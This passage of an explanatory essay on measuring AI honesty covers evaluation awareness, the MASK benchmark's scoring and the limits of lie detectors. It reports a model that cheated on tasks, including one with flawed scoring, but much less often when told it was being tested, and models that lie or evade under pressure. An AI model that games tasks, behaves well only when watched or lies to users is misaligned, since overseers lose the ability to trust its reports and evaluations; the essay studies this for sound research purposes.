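Honest behaviour may also depend on whether a situation looks like a test. Peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, the share of runs with cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task that had flawed scoring but wasn't designed as a trap. The experiments were tentative and took only a couple of days, but Fable 5.2's large drop fits neither a rigid habit nor a general commitment to honesty. Either a policy of behaving well when tested or a prediction about how an assistant under observation would act would explain it.

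MASK has this problem too, because a capable model may recognise the pressure prompt as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which internal evidence linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. That figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model more or less honest. To find out whether honesty training has spread, researchers would need to vary the signs of a test separately from the subject and the pressure.

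### What to report on any view

Some practical conclusions don't depend on what token probabilities are. One is to report accuracy and consistency separately. In the invented case of 100 items, suppose 72 of the 90 stable neutral answers were true, and under pressure the model replaced a true answer with a false one 16 times and a false answer with a true one 4 times.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
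| Accuracy: neutral answers that were true | 72 of 90, or 80% |
| Consistency: pressured answers that matched the neutral ones | 70 of 90, or 78% |
| Pressured answers that were true | 60 of 90, or 67% |

Better knowledge would improve the first figure, and greater resistance to pressure would improve the second. Someone who has to act on an answer given under pressure will care most about the third. The MASK rule counts all 20 changes as lies, including the 4 that gave the user a true answer.

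Evasions and unstable answers should also be reported separately. A second model might also match its neutral answer 70 times and have 10 unstable items, but evade 15 questions and contradict itself only 5 times. Its MASK honesty score would be 95 per cent, compared with 80 for the first model, even though both stood by their neutral answers equally often. The LessWrong post *smarter models lie less* makes this objection to scores based only on the rate of lying. In another LessWrong post, *the mask benchmark*, the benchmark's developers defend giving a completely evasive model a lying rate of zero on the grounds that they set out to measure false statements, but they acknowledge that leaving something out can also manipulate what a user believes.

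A lie detector can likewise be useful without revealing beliefs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that detectors will help auditors find bad behaviour, from a *strong hope*, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. Their best detector for the large model GLM 5.1, excluding any that read its written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Suppose it errs equally often on lies and honest replies, and 100 of 10,000 replies are lies. It would catch 91 lies but also flag 891 honest replies, so fewer than one in ten of its warnings would be correct.
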